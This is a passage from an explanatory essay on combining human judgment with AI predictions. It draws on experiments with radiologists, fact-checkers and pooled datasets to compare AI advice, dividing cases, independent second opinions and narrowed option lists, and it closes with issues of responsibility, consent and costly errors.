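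Automation doesn't remove human error or selective publication. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. This could mean that disappointing small studies went unpublished, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.53. The shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone seems more reliable, although it shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 when the researchers dropped outlying experiments.

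### What the person has to add

A person using AI can do better than the AI alone only if the person knows something the AI doesn't and the final decision uses it. Either condition can fail on its own. For example, a radiologist may find nothing in an X-ray beyond what the AI finds, or may know from the patient's history that the AI is wrong and still defer to it.

Using the extra knowledge is difficult because people have to work out how much of the AI's evidence they have already counted. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a doctor estimates from an image that a patient has a 70% chance of having it. An AI produces the same estimate from the same image. If the two estimates are based on independent evidence, the doctor should now be 84% sure. If the AI's estimate is based only on what the doctor already noticed, the doctor should stay at 70%. Treating shared evidence as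 independent is called correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyzes what happens as AI improves and people keep making this mistake. Beyond some level of ability, the AI alone does better than the person, whether or not the person gets its advice. The AI has to be clearly better than the person to reach that level if their information overlaps moderately, but only slightly better if they have almost the same information.

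The room for complementarity also shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more accurate, because it leaves fewer errors for the person to correct. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent. The AI is wrong and the person right in only 0.7% of cases, while the AI is right and the person wrong in 29.7%. Campagner and colleagues proved a condition which implies that, to beat the AI, even someone who spots every wrong recommendation must reject fewer than 2.4% of the right ones that contradict them. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people rejected 66% of the right recommendations that contradicted them. With the acceptance rates from those datasets, the person in this example would be right about 80% of the time. People would probably defer more to an AI this accurate, but most of the benefit would then come from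 not overriding it.

### Radiologists with an AI that beat most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities for various medical conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the history. The researchers measured accuracy against the judgments of five experienced chest specialists.

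The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. Seeing the history also brought their estimates 4% closer to the standard.

Seeing the AI's predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the standard. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was uncertain.

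Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined evidence. In terms of odds,

new odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence)^0.26

Here the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction raises or lowers the usual odds of the condition. An exponent of 1 gives a source full weight, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence.

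Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 5% chance of having it. The AI then estimates 30%, which is almost 4 times the usual odds. By the formula, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 10%. But if the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already dismissed, the estimate should stay at 5%. People can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it in particular cases.

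The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and radiologists got no feedback to help them learn its strengths. Long use may change how they respond. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned to trust a good system or because they had less time to question its findings, and mortality is too blunt a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

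### Dividing the cases

If people combine evidence badly, a designer can let the AI decide some cases and leave the rest to people. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the AI's role also varied from case to case because it had learned when to give advice, but a person still decided every case.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases between AI and radiologists for one finding, cloudy areas in the lungs. If missing this finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than it saves. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction much more often.

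*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested such a division on new participants, who judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

They first showed 1,501 people the AI's probability that each statement was true and measured how often people were right at each level. When the probability was 50%, following the AI would have been right half the time, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was 24%, calling the statement false would have been right 76% of the time, and people were right only 73% of the time. The resulting rule is to leave a statement to people when the AI's probability is between 33% and 69%, and otherwise to use the AI's answer.

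A second experiment compared several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Advice on every statement achieved augmentation without complementarity, the same pattern as in the meta-analyses. Dividing the statements between people and the AI achieved complementarity. When the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This makes sense, because the AI's probability carries little information when it is unsure.

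Unlike the radiologists, these participants gave the AI's evidence roughly the right weight but were far too confident in their own. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the neglect of the AI by only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. If so, telling people how accurate an AI is would help radiologists more than amateurs.

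People could search the web and the AI couldn't, which probably explains much of what people added. The researchers later recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as before and didn't test new participants. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, and people who saw its probability for every statement would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of statements between the AI and people would still leave 14% to people but would reach just 86.7%. The gap to 100% also overstates the AI's mistakes, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

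So the best arrangement for this task would still include people, but removing them would barely reduce accuracy. Giving people advice on every case, the most common arrangement in practice, would be worse than either.

### Keeping the judgments independent

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge the case separately, with the person never seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The people need to be good at the task, but they don't need to be good at judging advice.

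In the earlier example, where a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors, this arrangement would be right 82.6% of the time. The person reached the same accuracy by accepting the AI's advice in 70% of the disagreements where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. The results match because a second person who is right 70% of the time sides with the AI at those same rates, without having to assess it.

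Berger and colleagues tested the idea by reanalysing the ten datasets, which cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, re-arrest and other subjects. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided together. In all ten datasets, combining independent judgments in this way was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled difference of 4.45 points.

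The benefit comes from how the second person resolves disagreements:

| AI contradicts the first person and is | Share of cases | Advised people accept the AI's answer | Second person sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 13% | 20% | 53% |

The second person is worse than advised people at stopping the AI's mistakes, because people also tend to get wrong the cases the AI gets wrong. But advised people reject so much good advice that they do worse overall.

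By these averages, independent judgments gain 0.21 × 0.71 − 0.13 × 0.53, or about 8 points, over people alone. Letting the AI settle every disagreement would also gain 8 points (21 − 13), without the second person. Independent judgments did beat the AI alone in some datasets, but on average, accuracy is not a reason to prefer them to automation.

They also take more labour, because a second person would have to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The advised people had no such help, so part of the advantage may come from the second opinion. A fairer test would give advised people a second opinion too.

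The benefit of this arrangement depends on how accurate the second person is. When the first person was among the least accurate third of participants and the second was among the most accurate third, the arrangement beat AI advice by 17 points. When both were among the least accurate third, it did slightly worse than advice. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and its few senior doctors read only the disputed ones. The arrangement works badly when nobody is good at the task. On hotel reviews, for example, where people were right 51% of the time, some forms of advice with explanations did better.

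### Narrowing the options

An AI can also rule answers out and leave the person to choose among the rest. For example, it might tell someone identifying an animal that the animal is a wolf, a husky or a coyote. A method called conformal prediction makes the list just long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, so the list is longer when the AI is less sure.

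If people must choose from the list,

accuracy = P(list contains the right answer) × P(person picks it from the list)

If a list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and the person picks it in 90% of those cases, accuracy is 85.5%. A list of every possible answer gives no help. Shortening the list makes picking easier but leaves out the right answer more often, and a list with only one answer automates the decision.

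Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also choose an answer outside it, presumably because those given the choice went outside the list more often when it contained the right answer than when it didn't.

Narrowing the options is a compromise between advice and automation. The person still does some of the work, and can use knowledge that the AI lacks to choose among the remaining answers. But a doctor who is certain that the list omits the right diagnosis can't choose that diagnosis. A hospital could let doctors choose one that isn't listed after getting a second opinion, which would correct some of the AI's omissions while discouraging casual refusals.

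### Responsibility, consent and knowledge that nobody records

All of these alternatives reduce the person's power to refuse. The usual objection is that someone must be responsible for the decision, and an algorithm can't be. If an AI decides the cases it is confident about, no doctor reviews them. The hospital could accept responsibility for the rule that assigns the cases, much as it does for a laboratory machine, but the patient would have nobody to ask about their case.

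Independent judgments answer this objection better than advice does, because at least one person always reaches the final decision without the AI. Advice can answer it less well than it appears to, since a doctor who has three minutes per patient and usually accepts the AI's answer takes the blame for decisions they had little chance to examine.

The experiments in this section score answers against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, which is reasonable when the question is whether an X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. But whether to have an operation depends on which risks the patient is willing to take, and even a perfect prediction of the patient's choice doesn't replace their consent. A hospital could therefore automate the reading of the X-ray and still have a duty to advise the patient about treatment. Likewise, the driver who prefers the coastal road should get advice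 about the route.

People may also have information that the AI lacks. The radiology experiment shows that this information can matter, and that its effect can be measured by giving it to people in some cases, withholding it in others and comparing the results. But much of what doctors know is only temporarily unavailable to AI systems. Clinical histories already exist as text, and the main obstacle to training an AI on them was removing patients' private details. As AI systems get access to more records, people's advantage will increasingly be in things that nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks or whether they are likely to take the medicine.

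One way to use such knowledge is to ask the person for facts instead of a judgment, and have the AI combine them with its own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues note that people might then exaggerate to get the decision they want. The benefit of the extra knowledge also has to outweigh the mistakes that come with it. The merchants at the car parts retailer presumably had information about their shops that the system lacked, but their overrides still reduced profitability on average.

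The most persuasive reason to keep a person involved where the AI is more accurate may be that some errors are far worse than others, a point Vaccaro and colleagues raise in their 2024 paper. Suppose that in every thousand cases an AI makes ten ordinary errors and one disastrous error, which is a hundred times as bad. The total harm equals that of 110 ordinary errors. A person who wrongly overrules the AI 20 times but prevents half of the disasters reduces the total to 80, even though the system becomes less accurate. Experiments that give each person 30 or 50 cases and count right answers would record only the fall in accuracy. To test whether people catch disastrous errors, researchers would have to plant them among hundreds of routine cases and weight each mistake by the harm it would cause.
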